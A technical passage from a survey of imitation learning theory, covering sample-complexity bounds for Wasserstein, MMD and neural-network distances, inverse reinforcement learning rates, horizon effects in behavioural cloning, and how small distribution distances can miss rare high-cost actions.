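Bounding the estimation error for MMD doesn't require a covering argument, because the error in the mean embedding is an average of m independent vectors with mean zero. Its expected squared length is therefore 1/m times that of one vector. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, the expected MMD between ν̂ and ν_E is at most 1/√m in any dimension.

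The table lists the sample sizes for an error of 0.1. The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, and the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 1. Inputs are measured from the centre of the cube, so their length is at most √d/2. The Rademacher bound that Ji and Liang quote for such networks then gives an expected error of at most 2.67√(d/m). With these choices, both classes contain only 1-Lipschitz rewards, so an error of 0.1 is on the same scale in every column.

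| Dimension | W1 | MMD | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 15; about 4,500 are enough | 100 are enough | 1,421 are enough |
| 10 | At least 1.5 billion | 100 are enough | 7,103 are enough |
| 50 | At least 2 × 10⁶² | 100 are enough | 35,514 are enough |

The figure of 4,500 comes from a bound of Chewi and colleagues that compares the two distributions frequency by frequency.

The W1 column grows partly because the cube's diagonal is √d, so an error of 0.1 is a smaller fraction of it as d increases. Shrinking the cube until its diagonal is 1 reduces the minimum number of samples to about 15,000 at d = 10 and 7 × 10¹⁹ at d = 50. The exponent stays the same, so halving the error in ten dimensions still takes about 1,000 times as many samples for W1, compared with four times as many for MMD or networks.

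A more sophisticated estimate of ν_E doesn't help in general. For d of 3 or more, Chewi and colleagues prove that every method has an expected W1 error of at least order m^(−1/d) for some distribution on the cube. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) adds that, without further assumptions, estimating the distance between two distributions is as hard as estimating the distributions themselves. Adversarial training increases the error by comparing small batches. Stanczuk and colleagues point out that even a perfect critic for two batches would give a loss far from the true W1.

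### A learner that memorises the record

In high dimensions, a learner can exploit the sampling error of W1. In Lemma 1 of Arora and colleagues, a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate has a W1 distance of at least 1.1 from its own sample, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2. The lemma as printed omits a necessary limit on the sample size, since W1 goes to zero as the sample grows. Arora and colleagues apply it to sample sizes polynomial in d.

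Draws from this Gaussian have a length close to 1, and in high dimensions two independent draws are almost perpendicular, so they are about √2 apart. At d = 1,000, the probability that a new draw lands within 1.1 of a given typical sample point is at most about 10⁻³⁰. Even with a billion sample points, nearly all of the distribution's weight is more than 1.1 from every one of them.

Suppose an expert has a single state and draws its action from this Gaussian. One learner has exactly the expert's policy, and a second picks a recorded action at random each time. The estimated W1 distance from the expert is at least 1.1 for the first learner and zero for the second, but the true distances are the reverse. Training against the empirical W1 therefore favours the learner that memorises the recorded actions, at any realistic sample size.

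The memoriser also has an estimated distance of zero under MMD or a small network class, but here its true distance is small too. For MMD, the true distance is at most about 1/√m. For networks with p parameters, it is at most ε once the record has about p/ε² points, up to a logarithmic factor. Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues extends this result to any two distributions. With samples of that size, the estimated neural net distance between them is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). The same sample of real data can be used throughout training if the logarithm of the number of training rounds is at most p.

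Memorising is harder in most decision processes than in this example. A policy chooses actions but not states, so when transitions are random it usually can't return to the exact states in the record.

### Demonstrations that come as trajectories

The bounds so far assume independent pairs, but a demonstration is a trajectory in which each state depends on the last. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues covers n trajectories of T steps each, under an assumption about how quickly the expert's process forgets its past. The mixing coefficient β(k) measures how much knowledge of the process up to now can change the probability of events at least k steps later. Chen and colleagues assume that it falls at least as fast as

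β(k) ≤ β₀ exp(−β₁k^α)

for positive constants β₀, β₁ and α, and that the process starts in its long-run distribution. Let π̂ be a policy whose estimated distance from the expert is within ε of the smallest possible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

d_R(π_E, π̂) − inf_π d_R(π_E, π) ≤ C·B·√(log N(1/√M) / M) + C·B·√(log(1/δ) / M) + ε

where C is a constant, B limits the size of the rewards, and

M = nT/ζ, with ζ = (log(β₀T/δ) / β₁)^(1/α)

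M acts as the number of independent samples, with each run of about ζ consecutive steps counting as one. In the proof, Chen and colleagues cut every trajectory into blocks of roughly this length and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Any two blocks in the same group have at least one whole block between them, so they are nearly independent. Chen and colleagues then replace the blocks with truly independent ones, add a small correction for the remaining dependence, and finish with a Rademacher argument.

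The cart example uses ten trajectories of 1,000 steps, with δ = 0.05, α = 1 and β₀ = 2. Under π₁, the cart crosses from L half of the time and from R a quarter of the time, so the influence of the current station shrinks by a factor of four at each step. Then ζ is about 7.6, and the 10,000 recorded pairs count as about 1,300 independent ones. If the cart instead crosses from either station only once in 200 steps on average, ζ is about 1,050, and the same number of pairs counts as about nine independent ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a perfectly regular gait, because the gait is periodic and its starting phase affects every later step, even though its time averages converge.

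Chen and colleagues work out two cases. For a reward θᵀg(s,a) with q features, where the length of θ is at most B_θ and the features have Lipschitz constant ρ, the main term is of order

ρB_θ √(q log(ρB_θ√M) / M)

For a ReLU network with D layers of width w, whose matrices never lengthen a vector, it is of order

√(w²D log(D√(wM)) / M)

Both errors shrink like 1/√M, apart from the logarithm. The factor w²D is roughly the number of weights, and Ji and Liang avoid this kind of count by using norms. The factor q in the first case is also avoidable for independent samples, because the closed form of MMD gives an error that depends on the norm of the feature vector rather than the number of features.

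The theorem does not give a useful bound for W1 in two or more dimensions. For 1-Lipschitz rewards, log N(1/√M) is of order M^(d/2), so the first term is of order M^(d/4 − 1/2). This term stays constant at d = 2 and grows with more data when d > 2. This happens because the theorem covers the class at a single scale, whereas the proof of the m^(−1/d) rate for independent samples uses chaining.

### Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper

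Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on three simulated tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). For each task, they trained an expert with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, and recorded 500 trajectories.

The reward network had two hidden layers, with 1,024 and 512 ReLU neurons. Chen and colleagues trained every layer in the neural version. In the "kernel" version, they froze the hidden layers at random weights and trained only the output weights. They updated the kernel reward either once or ten times per policy update and averaged the results over five runs.

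One update and ten updates gave similar performance. The neural reward did slightly better than the kernel reward, but its training tended to be less stable and took longer to converge. These results bear on Chen and colleagues' separate theory of optimisation. They don't test Theorem 1, because every experiment used 500 demonstrations and the plots show average reward instead of an R-distance. The neural reward's slight advantage fits the idea that a richer class helps when data are plentiful, but all three tasks had abundant data, so they can't show where that advantage would disappear.

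### Whether a good rate for a weak distance is cheap

MMD converges quickly partly because it is insensitive to some differences that W1 detects. Chewi and colleagues suggest reading its rate cautiously, since a sample that is far from its source in W1 can be close in MMD. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) makes this precise. Suppose that some inequality W1 ≤ C · MMD^a held for every distribution in a broad class. Between a continuous distribution in d dimensions and a sample of m points from it, W1 is of order at least m^(−1/d) and MMD is of order m^(−1/2), so a can be at most 2/d. In ten dimensions, halving the resulting bound on W1 would require an MMD 32 times smaller and therefore about 1,000 times as many samples. Estimating W1 directly requires the same increase, so the paper concludes that doing better requires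 restrictions on the distributions.

Real problems often have such restrictions. For example, the expert may use only a small part of the space. A robot may report a hundred joint angles and speeds while its gait stays near a two-dimensional surface. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that the W1 rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, not on the number of recorded variables, and *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves sharp rates of this kind on general compact metric spaces. Chewi and colleagues also cite a result that, when the expert and the learner occupy sets of different dimensions, the convergence rate of the estimated distance between them depends on the smaller dimension.

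Smoothness also reduces the number of samples needed. If the expert's density has s derivatives, in a suitable average sense, Chewi and colleagues obtain a W1 error of order m^(−(s+1)/(d+2s)) by keeping only the low frequencies of the demonstration data. In ten dimensions with s = 10, halving the error takes about 6.6 times as many samples, compared with about 1,000 times as many without the smoothness assumption. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* notes that such estimators are harder to compute. They also don't suit a deterministic expert with continuous actions, whose visitation distribution has no density over state-action pairs.

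Prior knowledge about the policy can make even TV easy to estimate. On the circle, suppose the expert is one of the 200 policies A₁, …, A₁₀₀ and B₁, …, B₁₀₀. Any wrong candidate agrees with the expert on at most two thirds of the circle, so it matches all m recorded pairs with probability at most (2/3)^m. With 21 pairs, the chance that any wrong candidate matches them all is below 5%. If none does, the learner knows the policy exactly, including its finest switching. But if the expert chose its action on each of 100,000 arcs by tossing a coin in advance, the recorded pairs contain no information about the other arcs, and a learner that has seen half the arcs must guess on the rest.

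Restricting the reward class can also make the distance easier to estimate. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a line, computes W1 there, and averages the result over all directions. It is also an R-distance, where R consists of averages of 1-Lipschitz rewards that each depend on one projection of the input. For inputs in the unit ball, its expected sampling error is at most 1/√m in any dimension. It is again weaker than W1, but it still bounds the difference in expected reward if the true reward belongs to R.

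### Recent rates for inverse reinforcement learning

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study fixed-length tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner looks for the weights under which the expert is least suboptimal. A bonus of β times the randomness of the actions is added to the reward, which makes the best policy for each reward unique.

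Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like 1/√n in the number of expert trajectories n. They prove a bound that shrinks like 1/n on how much the KL divergence exceeds the smallest value that any reward in the class can achieve.

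The proof uses the curvature of the learner's loss. Replacing the expert's true average features with averages from the demonstrations adds only a linear term to the loss, and the error in those averages is of order 1/√n. Since the loss is curved, the linear term moves its minimum by order 1/√n. Near its minimum, the true loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss is of order 1/n. The theorem requires curvature in every direction and a sufficiently large n, but the expert doesn't have to visit every state.

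The gain over 1/√n is smaller when expressed as a TV, because 2 · TV² ≤ KL. A KL divergence of order 1/n gives a TV of order 1/√n, where the earlier rate would have given n^(−1/4). Even so, TV over whole trajectories can shrink at the same rate as MMD, although it is a stronger distance. If transitions are deterministic and the expert is optimal for some reward in the class, with the same bonus, the expected KL divergence is about d/(2n) for large n, where d is the number of reward features, regardless of the dimension of the state. Reaching a TV of 0.1 then takes about 25d trajectories, or 250 for ten features. The same number is enough for the visitation distributions, averaged over the steps of the task, because the TV between them is no larger than the TV between the trajectories.

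Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in this deterministic case, no estimator can recover the reward weights at a faster rate, up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, their upper and lower bounds can differ.

Behavioural cloning has comparable guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that Foster and colleagues (2024) and Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) bounded the error of cloning by maximum likelihood in squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between trajectory distributions. The 2024 rate is also 1/n when the expert's policy belongs to a suitable class. Computation aside, inverse reinforcement learning has the advantage when a few features describe the expert's reward but the expert's policy is hard to write down directly, and cloning has the advantage in the opposite case.

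All of these rates depend on choosing the right class. If no weighting of the features explains the expert, the KL bound includes a constant multiple of the best achievable divergence, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments, so it is unclear how often hand-picked or pretrained features are good enough for the fast rate to matter in practice.

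## What a small distance guarantees about reward

If the true reward r lies in R, the expert earns at most d_R(π_E, π_L) more than the learner, by the definition of the R-distance. The learner therefore loses no reward through differences in behaviour that don't affect earnings under any reward in R. On the circle, for example, A_n and B_n never take the same action, but they earn the same under any reward that depends only on the state.

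The main argument for a small class is that it only has to contain the expert's objective. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of moments, the expected values of the functions in a class. A learner that matches the expert's moments for a class containing the expert's objective performs exactly as well as the expert. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) considers a task of T steps in which the learner knows d candidate rewards, one of which is the true one. Up to a constant, T² ln(d/δ)/ε² expert trajectories are then enough to bring the learner's whole distribution of total reward within ε of the expert's in W1, with probability 1−δ. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles that number.

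*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also assumes that the true reward lies in R, but its expert may follow a policy that the learner can't represent. The learner tries to do well under every reward in R, but even its best available policy may remain some distance from the expert's. By contrast, if the true reward lies outside R, the learner can reach a distance of zero and still earn less reward than the expert.

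### When the true reward lies outside the class

The distance still limits the loss if some combination of rewards in R comes close to the true one. Let g = c₀ + c₁r₁ + … + c_k r_k, where every r_i belongs to R, and let C = |c₁| + … + |c_k| be the coefficient size of g. Let e be the largest value of |r − g| over all state-action pairs. Splitting r into g and r − g gives

J(π; r) − J(π′; r) = Σ_i c_i [J(π; r_i) − J(π′; r_i)] + [J(π; r − g) − J(π′; r − g)]

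If R contains the negative of each of its rewards, the sum is at most C · d_R, which is the bound of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues for rewards in the span. In the last bracket, both expected values lie between −e and e. Therefore

|J(π; r) − J(π′; r)| ≤ C · d_R(π, π′) + 2e

In an example on the circle, let w_m be the reward that equals sin(2πms) for action 1 and −sin(2πms) for action 0. The class R consists of w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ and their negatives. Each true reward in the table also equals the wave listed for action 1 and the negative of that wave for action 0. The last column compares A₅ with B₅, whose R-distance is zero because they differ only at frequencies 5, 15, 25 and so on.

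| True reward | C | e | Bound when d_R = 0.01 | Actual difference, A₅ and B₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2w₁ − w₃ | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Triangular wave of height 1, one cycle | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Square wave that follows A₅'s switching | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The combination g = 0.81w₁ − 0.09w₃ stays within 0.099 of the triangular wave. The bound with this g never falls below 0.199, however small d_R becomes, so it overstates the difference in expected reward between A₅ and B₅. No combination of the four waves comes closer than 1 to the square wave, so the bound for the square wave is 2, which already holds for any reward between −1 and 1.

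The largest error is a harsh measure when the true reward jumps. Suppose a driver loses one unit whenever the car is on the kerb. A continuous g must miss this reward by at least half a unit somewhere, so with 1-Lipschitz rewards the bound is at least 1, which is useless. But the derivation only needs the average of r − g under each policy. Let g fall steadily from 0 to −1 over the last 10 centimetres before the kerb, a slope of 10 per metre, and equal r everywhere else. Then r − g is never negative, so the learner's average of r − g can only reduce its loss, and

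J(π_E; r) − J(π_L; r) ≤ 10 · W1 + the expert's share of time within 10 cm of the kerb

If W1 is 0.002 metres and the expert spends 1% of its time in that strip, the learner loses at most 0.03. We can use the demonstrations to estimate the fraction of time the expert spends there.

Potential shaping can also tighten the bound, because g may approximate any shaped version of r. Take the cart at γ = 0.8, with a class that contains only a reward of 1 for crossing from L, a reward of 1 for crossing from R, and their negatives. Each of these rewards gives the same value for staying at L as for staying at R, so no combination comes closer than ½ to a true reward of 1 for staying at R, and the bound is 1. After shaping, the true reward becomes 4 for crossing from L and −5 for crossing from R, which gives C = 9 and e = 0. The distance between π₁ and π₂ is 0.0625, so the bound drops to 0.5625, compared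 with an actual difference of 0.25.

### The compatible coefficient

Xu and colleagues use the case e = 0 to derive a guarantee for adversarial imitation. For a class D of discriminators, their compatible coefficient ‖r‖_D is the smallest coefficient size with which functions in D, plus a constant, add up to r. If r lies in the span of D, then with probability at least 1−δ the learner's loss in discounted reward is at most

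‖r‖_D / (1−γ) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The approximation error is the smallest estimated distance from the expert that any available policy achieves. The estimation error comes from the limited sample and grows with the complexity of D. The optimisation error is the amount by which the trained policy's estimated distance exceeds the smallest achievable one.

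In Xu and colleagues' formula, the coefficient is a total weight, which can be well below one, although they describe it as the minimum number of functions needed to represent r. The weight depends on the scale of the functions in D, but the bound doesn't.

Adding functions to D can lower the coefficient but never raise it, while the estimation error can only go up. A designer therefore wants a class just large enough to express the true reward with a small coefficient. The designer can't use the theorem to find that class, because computing the coefficient requires the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. The theorem also gives no bound for a reward outside the span of D. The general argument covers that case by adding 2e/(1−γ), which more data doesn't reduce. At γ = 0.99, the triangular wave's error of e = 0.099 allows a loss of about 20, where discounted sums range from −100 to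 100.

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same coefficient for a learner that moves to an environment with different dynamics.

### Three demonstrations on three robots

Xu and colleagues compared imitation methods on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Cloning and GAIL received the same three expert trajectories of 1,000 steps, and every result is an average over three random seeds. The table gives the learner's discounted reward as a percentage of the expert's.

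| Method | γ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.9 | 38% | 99% | 105% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.99 | 27% | 56% | 71% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.999 | 13% | 18% | 32% |
| GAIL | 0.9 | 18% | 95% | 99% |
| GAIL | 0.99 | 49% | 95% | 98% |
| GAIL | 0.999 | 81% | 98% | 92% |

Cloning gets worse on all three robots as the effective horizon grows from 10 steps to 1,000, while GAIL stays close to the expert on Hopper and Walker2d and improves on HalfCheetah. At 10 steps, cloning does at least as well as GAIL on every robot.

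Two apprenticeship learning methods, which use small classes of rewards, performed much less consistently. At γ = 0.999, feature matching reached 84% of the expert's reward on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah both methods had negative returns at every discount factor. Negative returns would be expected if the true reward for HalfCheetah lies far outside the span of the features, but poor optimisation could also cause them. A richer class did not guarantee a high return either. A Wasserstein version of GAIL, with a gradient penalty on its reward network, reached only 65%, 53% and 50% at γ = 0.999.

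To test the trade-off over the size of D, Xu and colleagues added a gradient penalty of varying strength to ordinary GAIL. Strengths of 0.1 and 1 worked better than no penalty or a strength of 10. This fits the theory, since a penalty makes the class effectively smaller. But the penalty also gives the policy a smoother reward to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Removing layers from the discriminator, which also lowers its theoretical complexity, made no significant difference to performance.

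### Why the horizon can count twice

A discounted sum is an expected reward divided by 1−γ, so a bound based on visitation distributions contains the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) once. The usual bound for cloning contains it twice. The reason involves the action value Q_L(s,a), the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following the learner's policy from then on. Replacing the learner's decisions with the expert's one step at a time, and adding up the changes, gives the performance difference lemma:

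J(π_E; r) − J(π_L; r) = Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_E(a|s) − π_L(a|s)] Q_L(s,a)

where μ_E is the expert's distribution over states. Like cloning, the right-hand side compares actions only in states that the expert visits. But it weights them by Q_L, which includes all the later consequences of an action. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the values of Q_L can be 2R_max/(1−γ) apart. Dividing by 1−γ once more, to get the discounted sum, gives

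loss ≤ 2R_max / (1−γ)² × average TV between the action probabilities

Xu and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit. The first action leads either to a good state that pays 1 at every later step or to a bad state that pays −1. The expert reaches the good state with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99 the learner loses 9.9. The expert spends only 1% of its discounted time in the first state, so the average TV between their action probabilities is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the bound is 10. (Their theorem uses the square root of a KL divergence instead, and that version of the bound is about 300 here.)

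The TV between the two visitation distributions in this example is 0.05, so the bound with a single horizon factor is 2 × 0.05/0.01, which is also 10. The two bounds agree because the same learner's error is a hundred times smaller when measured on actions than when measured on visits, which offsets the extra horizon factor. The extra factor is therefore a disadvantage of cloning only if the smaller action error is not correspondingly easier to reach.

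With enough structure it can be. For a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a finite class Π, Xu and colleagues bound the loss of cloning from m state-action pairs by

2R_max / (1−γ)² × [log|Π| + log(1/δ)] / m

If each trajectory supplies about 1/(1−γ) useful pairs, counting trajectories instead of pairs removes one of the two horizon factors. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning on whole trajectories also gives tight bounds on the loss under an unknown reward. If the total variation distance between two distributions over trajectories is 0.01, their expected total rewards differ by at most 1% of the range of total reward, so this step introduces only one horizon factor.

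Under long-run average reward there is no discount factor. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, obtains a bound in which the expert's mixing time τ takes its place. This is the number of steps after which the distribution over states is within a TV of ¼ of its long-run form, wherever the process started. The learner maximises a single fixed reward, which is 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. If the expert is deterministic and the learner earns 1−κ on this reward, then for every r between 0 and 1

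J(π_L; r) ≥ (1−κ) J(π_E; r) − 4τκ

The learner does what the expert would do between departures from the recorded pairs. In each of these stretches, it loses at most 4τ in total reward while the process settles. With τ = 10 and κ = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.041 per step.

One reward can replace the whole class of bounded rewards here because a learner scores close to 1 only if it almost always acts as the expert does. The method fails for a randomising expert, since some deterministic policy always maximises a fixed reward. It also needs a lot of data. Ciosek's guarantee requires a billion recorded steps for 100 states, a mixing time of 5 and a TV of 0.1.

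### Matching rewards or matching action values

Swamy and colleagues divide imitation methods mainly by whether they use r or Q. They consider tasks of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1. They scale the classes of functions to a comparable size and let ε be the largest average mismatch per step over the chosen class.

| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Worst-case loss, up to a constant |
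|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Access to the environment | εT |
| Action values, in the expert's states | Nothing | εT² |
| Action values, in the learner's states | Access to the environment and an expert who answers queries | εHT |

GAIL belongs in the first row, cloning in the second, and DAgger in the third. DAgger collects the expert's actions in states the learner has reached. The recoverability constant H bounds how much reward a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

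Their cliff example shows where the extra factor of T comes from. One wrong action at the start sends the learner over a cliff, where it loses one unit per step until the end. Suppose there are T = 100 steps and the average mismatch per step is ε = 0.001. If the learner matches rewards, including a reward for being at the bottom, it can fall with probability of only about 0.001, because it then spends about that share of its time there. It loses about 0.1. If the learner instead matches action values in the expert's states, the mistake appears only at the first step. The learner can then fall with probability 0.1 and lose about 10 with the same average mismatch.

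No policy can climb back up the cliff, so H is as large as T, and querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case. If the expert can undo any mistake in one step, H is 1 and the guarantee in the third row is as good as the one in the first.

Reward matching has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Suppose the learner walks along the edge for the whole task and steps off with probability κ at each step. Its expected loss is about κT²/2, or 0.5 for κ = 0.0001 and T = 100. To keep the reward mismatch at a fixed ε, the learner's error rate must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/T. The search can also be much harder. In a tree with two actions at each of 20 steps, a reward matcher must choose among 1,048,576 complete paths, while a learner that matches action values in the expert's states makes 20 separate choices between two actions.

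A small class of rewards doesn't imply a small class of action values. An action value also depends on the transition rule and the policy the learner follows afterwards, so a true reward built from five known features may have action values that no simple combination of those features can express. The case for a small class is strongest when the learner can run its policy and match rewards directly.

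How much the worst case matters depends on the task. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on two simulated robots, cloning recovered the expert's performance once it had enough data. On HalfCheetah, their reward-matching method AdRIL did so with far fewer demonstrations.

### Matching one step at a time

Sun and colleagues' method, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), matches the expert's observations step by step, training a separate policy for each step of the task.

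The general bound explains how errors build up. Let F_h be the class of functions at step h, and d_h the distance between the learner's and the expert's observations at that step. For a function g in F_{h+1}, let Γg(x) be the expected value of g at the next step if the expert acts at observation x. If the learner also used the expert's policy at step h, the difference in the expected value of g would equal the difference in the average of Γg over current observations. Suppose some function in F_h is always within b of Γg. Then the difference is at most d_h + 2b, which is the bound C · d_R + 2e with C = 1 and e = b. The policy that FAIL chooses does at least as well as the expert's, up to a training and sampling error ε, so

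d_{h+1} ≤ d_h + 2b + ε

Sun and colleagues call b the inherent Bellman error. After T steps the distance is at most T(2b + ε), and with a cost at every step the total loss can be of order T²(b + ε). Their theorem has this quadratic form even though they assume a single cost at the end, for which the recursion gives a bound linear in T. If the expert can take over for one step on request, they obtain a bound of Tε, which does not depend on the Bellman error.

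A larger class can also make b zero. For example, b = 0 for a class of bounded Lipschitz functions if the transition probabilities and the expert's policy change smoothly with the observation. The number of trajectories needed then grows exponentially with the dimension of the observations, as is usual for Lipschitz classes.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used MMD with a Gaussian kernel and compared FAIL with a version of GAIL that ignores actions. FAIL did significantly better on two reaching tasks that give a reward only for arriving at the target. GAIL did better in some settings on Swimmer, a task with a reward at every step. They suggest that GAIL loses the order of events by averaging observations over time, and that FAIL does less well on long tasks because it has to learn a new policy for every step.

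### Actions that are close but not equal

When actions are continuous, even a very good copy may never choose exactly the expert's action. If both policies are deterministic, the TV between their actions is then 1, and the bound for cloning becomes useless. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, replace TV with the W1 distance between the action distributions in each state. If the learner's action value changes by at most L_Q per unit of distance between actions, the performance difference lemma gives

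loss in discounted reward ≤ L_Q / (1−γ) × average W1 between the actions

where the average is over the states that the expert visits. This is the L · W1 bound with Q_L in place of the reward, so everything depends on whether L_Q is finite.

A smooth reward and smooth dynamics don't guarantee a smooth value function. Let L_r, L_p, L_π and L_Q be the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the transition rule, the policy and the action-value function. The standard bound is L_Q ≤ L_r/(1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)), provided that γL_p(1 + L_π) is below 1. Maran and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic in most applications. With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, it requires L_π to be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly respond to the state. They also show that without the condition the value function can be infinitely steep. In their example, the state grows by 15% at each step until it reaches a cap, and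 the reward equals the state. The value function's steepest slope is 7.27 at γ = 0.75 and unbounded at γ = 0.9.

A small change turns their example into an imitation problem. Let the next state be 1.15s + a, clipped to [−1, 1], with reward s, starting state 0 and γ = 0.99. The expert always chooses a = 0 and stays at 0. A learner that always chooses −0.001 is within 0.001 of the expert's action in every state, but its existing state error grows by 15% at each step, and it reaches −1 after 36 steps. It loses about 74.5 in discounted reward. A learner that always chooses −0.0001 still loses about 63.3, because it reaches −1 only 17 steps later. For very small errors, halving the loss requires an action error about 15,000 times smaller.

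Now suppose the expert corrects its position by choosing a = −0.5s, and the learner chooses −0.5s − 0.001. Deviations now shrink by 35% at each step, and the learner settles less than 0.003 from the expert. The action value has a slope of 2.78 in the action, so the bound is 2.78/0.01 × 0.001 = 0.278, which matches the actual loss to three decimal places. The standard condition fails here too, since γL_p(1 + L_π) is about 1.7. That condition adds the effects of the dynamics and the policy even when one cancels the other.

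The average W1 between actions is 0.001 for both pairs of policies, although the loss is 0.28 for one pair and 74.5 for the other. The W1 between visitation distributions does distinguish the pairs. It is at least 0.745 for the pair that drifts apart, because the reward s is 1-Lipschitz under any ground metric that is at least the distance between states.

Maran and colleagues offer two ways to keep a guarantee based on actions. First, they prove that in a process with Lipschitz dynamics and rewards, the value function is at least Hölder continuous, meaning that its changes are limited by some power of the distance between states. This leads to a bound that uses a power of W1 instead of W1 itself, and that can shrink as slowly as the loss does in the unstable example. Second, they add random noise to the expert's action before the environment executes it. If the noise distribution is smooth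 enough, averaging a bounded action value over the noise makes it Lipschitz, however irregular it was before. This gives the learner a stronger guarantee, but only relative to the noisy expert, which may earn less than the original.

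## Differences in behaviour that state-action rewards do not register

If the total variation distance (TV) between two policies' visitation distributions is zero, the R-distance between the policies is zero for every reward class R. The policies may still act differently in states that neither visits, or produce different sequences of actions. If TV is small but not zero, the remaining difference may lie in a few rare, high-stakes situations.

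### States that neither policy visits

Suppose the cart starts at L, with γ = 0.99, and policies P and Q both always stay there. They differ at R, where P would stay and Q would cross back. But neither policy ever reaches R, so both spend all their time on (L, stay) and the TV distance is zero.

Now suppose the track at L becomes slippery, so that a cart trying to stay there rolls to R with probability 0.05. Under P the cart never returns, so its share of time at L, d(L), satisfies d(L) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 d(L), which gives d(L) ≈ 0.168. Under Q it returns one step later, and a similar equation gives d(L) ≈ 0.953.

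| Situation | Time at L under P | Time at L under Q | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at L, no rolling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start at L, 5% chance of rolling | 0.168 | 0.953 | 0.832 |
| Start at R, no rolling | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Laroche and colleagues call the choice of action in unvisited states unimportant because the process almost surely never reaches them. A slippery track makes those states reachable, and a learner's own mistakes can too, as in behavioural cloning.

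One remedy is to compare the policies from a starting distribution that gives every state some weight. If the cart starts at R with probability 0.01 and the track is dry, the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.01. The expert must then also demonstrate from those starts, and only one trajectory in a hundred would begin at R.

### Rare and costly actions

Suppose two policies differ only in states that make up a fraction p of visits, and their actions there do not affect later states. Both then have the same distribution μ over states, and

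TV(ν_π, ν_π′) = Σ_s μ(s) · TV(π(·|s), π′(·|s)) ≤ p

because each term is zero where the policies agree and at most μ(s) where they differ.

For example, two programs each handle one prescription per step, and their actions do not affect which prescription comes next. One prescription in 100,000 combines drugs that are dangerous together. One program flags these prescriptions and the other dispenses them. Otherwise they act identically, so the total variation (TV) distance between them is 0.00001. Two programs that differ only in which of two identical label printers they use for 1% of prescriptions have a TV distance of 0.01, which is a thousand times larger.

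With rewards between 0 and 1, the careless program can lose at most 0.00001 per prescription. But if handling a prescription correctly earns a reward of 1 and dispensing a dangerous combination earns a reward of −1,000,000, the careless program earns about 10 less per prescription, which is ten times the reward for handling one correctly.

Letting every reward range over a million units would make the distance large enough to cover this loss. It would also put the two programs with different printers 10,000 apart, and multiply every sampling error by a million. A better class widens the range only where a large cost is plausible. Let b(x) be the largest size of reward, positive or negative, that the class allows at the state-action pair x. The witness reward is b(x) where π visits x more often than π′ and −b(x) where it visits x less often, so

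d_R(π, π′) = Σ_x b(x) |ν_π(x) − ν_π′(x)|

If b is 1,000,000 for dispensing a dangerous combination and 1 for everything else, the distance is about 10 between the careful and careless programs and 0.02 between the two with different printers. To set b this way, the designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. The demonstrations also have to include a prescription for a dangerous combination, and it takes about 300,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

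Imitation learners may do worse than their experts in rare cases, but the evidence is disputed. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared the costs of whole trajectories under experts and under policies trained with GAIL on five simulated control tasks. On most tasks, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst trajectories, was much higher for GAIL than for the expert. Adding a CVaR term to GAIL's objective reduced it. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) did not find this poor performance with the same GAIL code, and notes that the simulators are deterministic, so only the policies add randomness.

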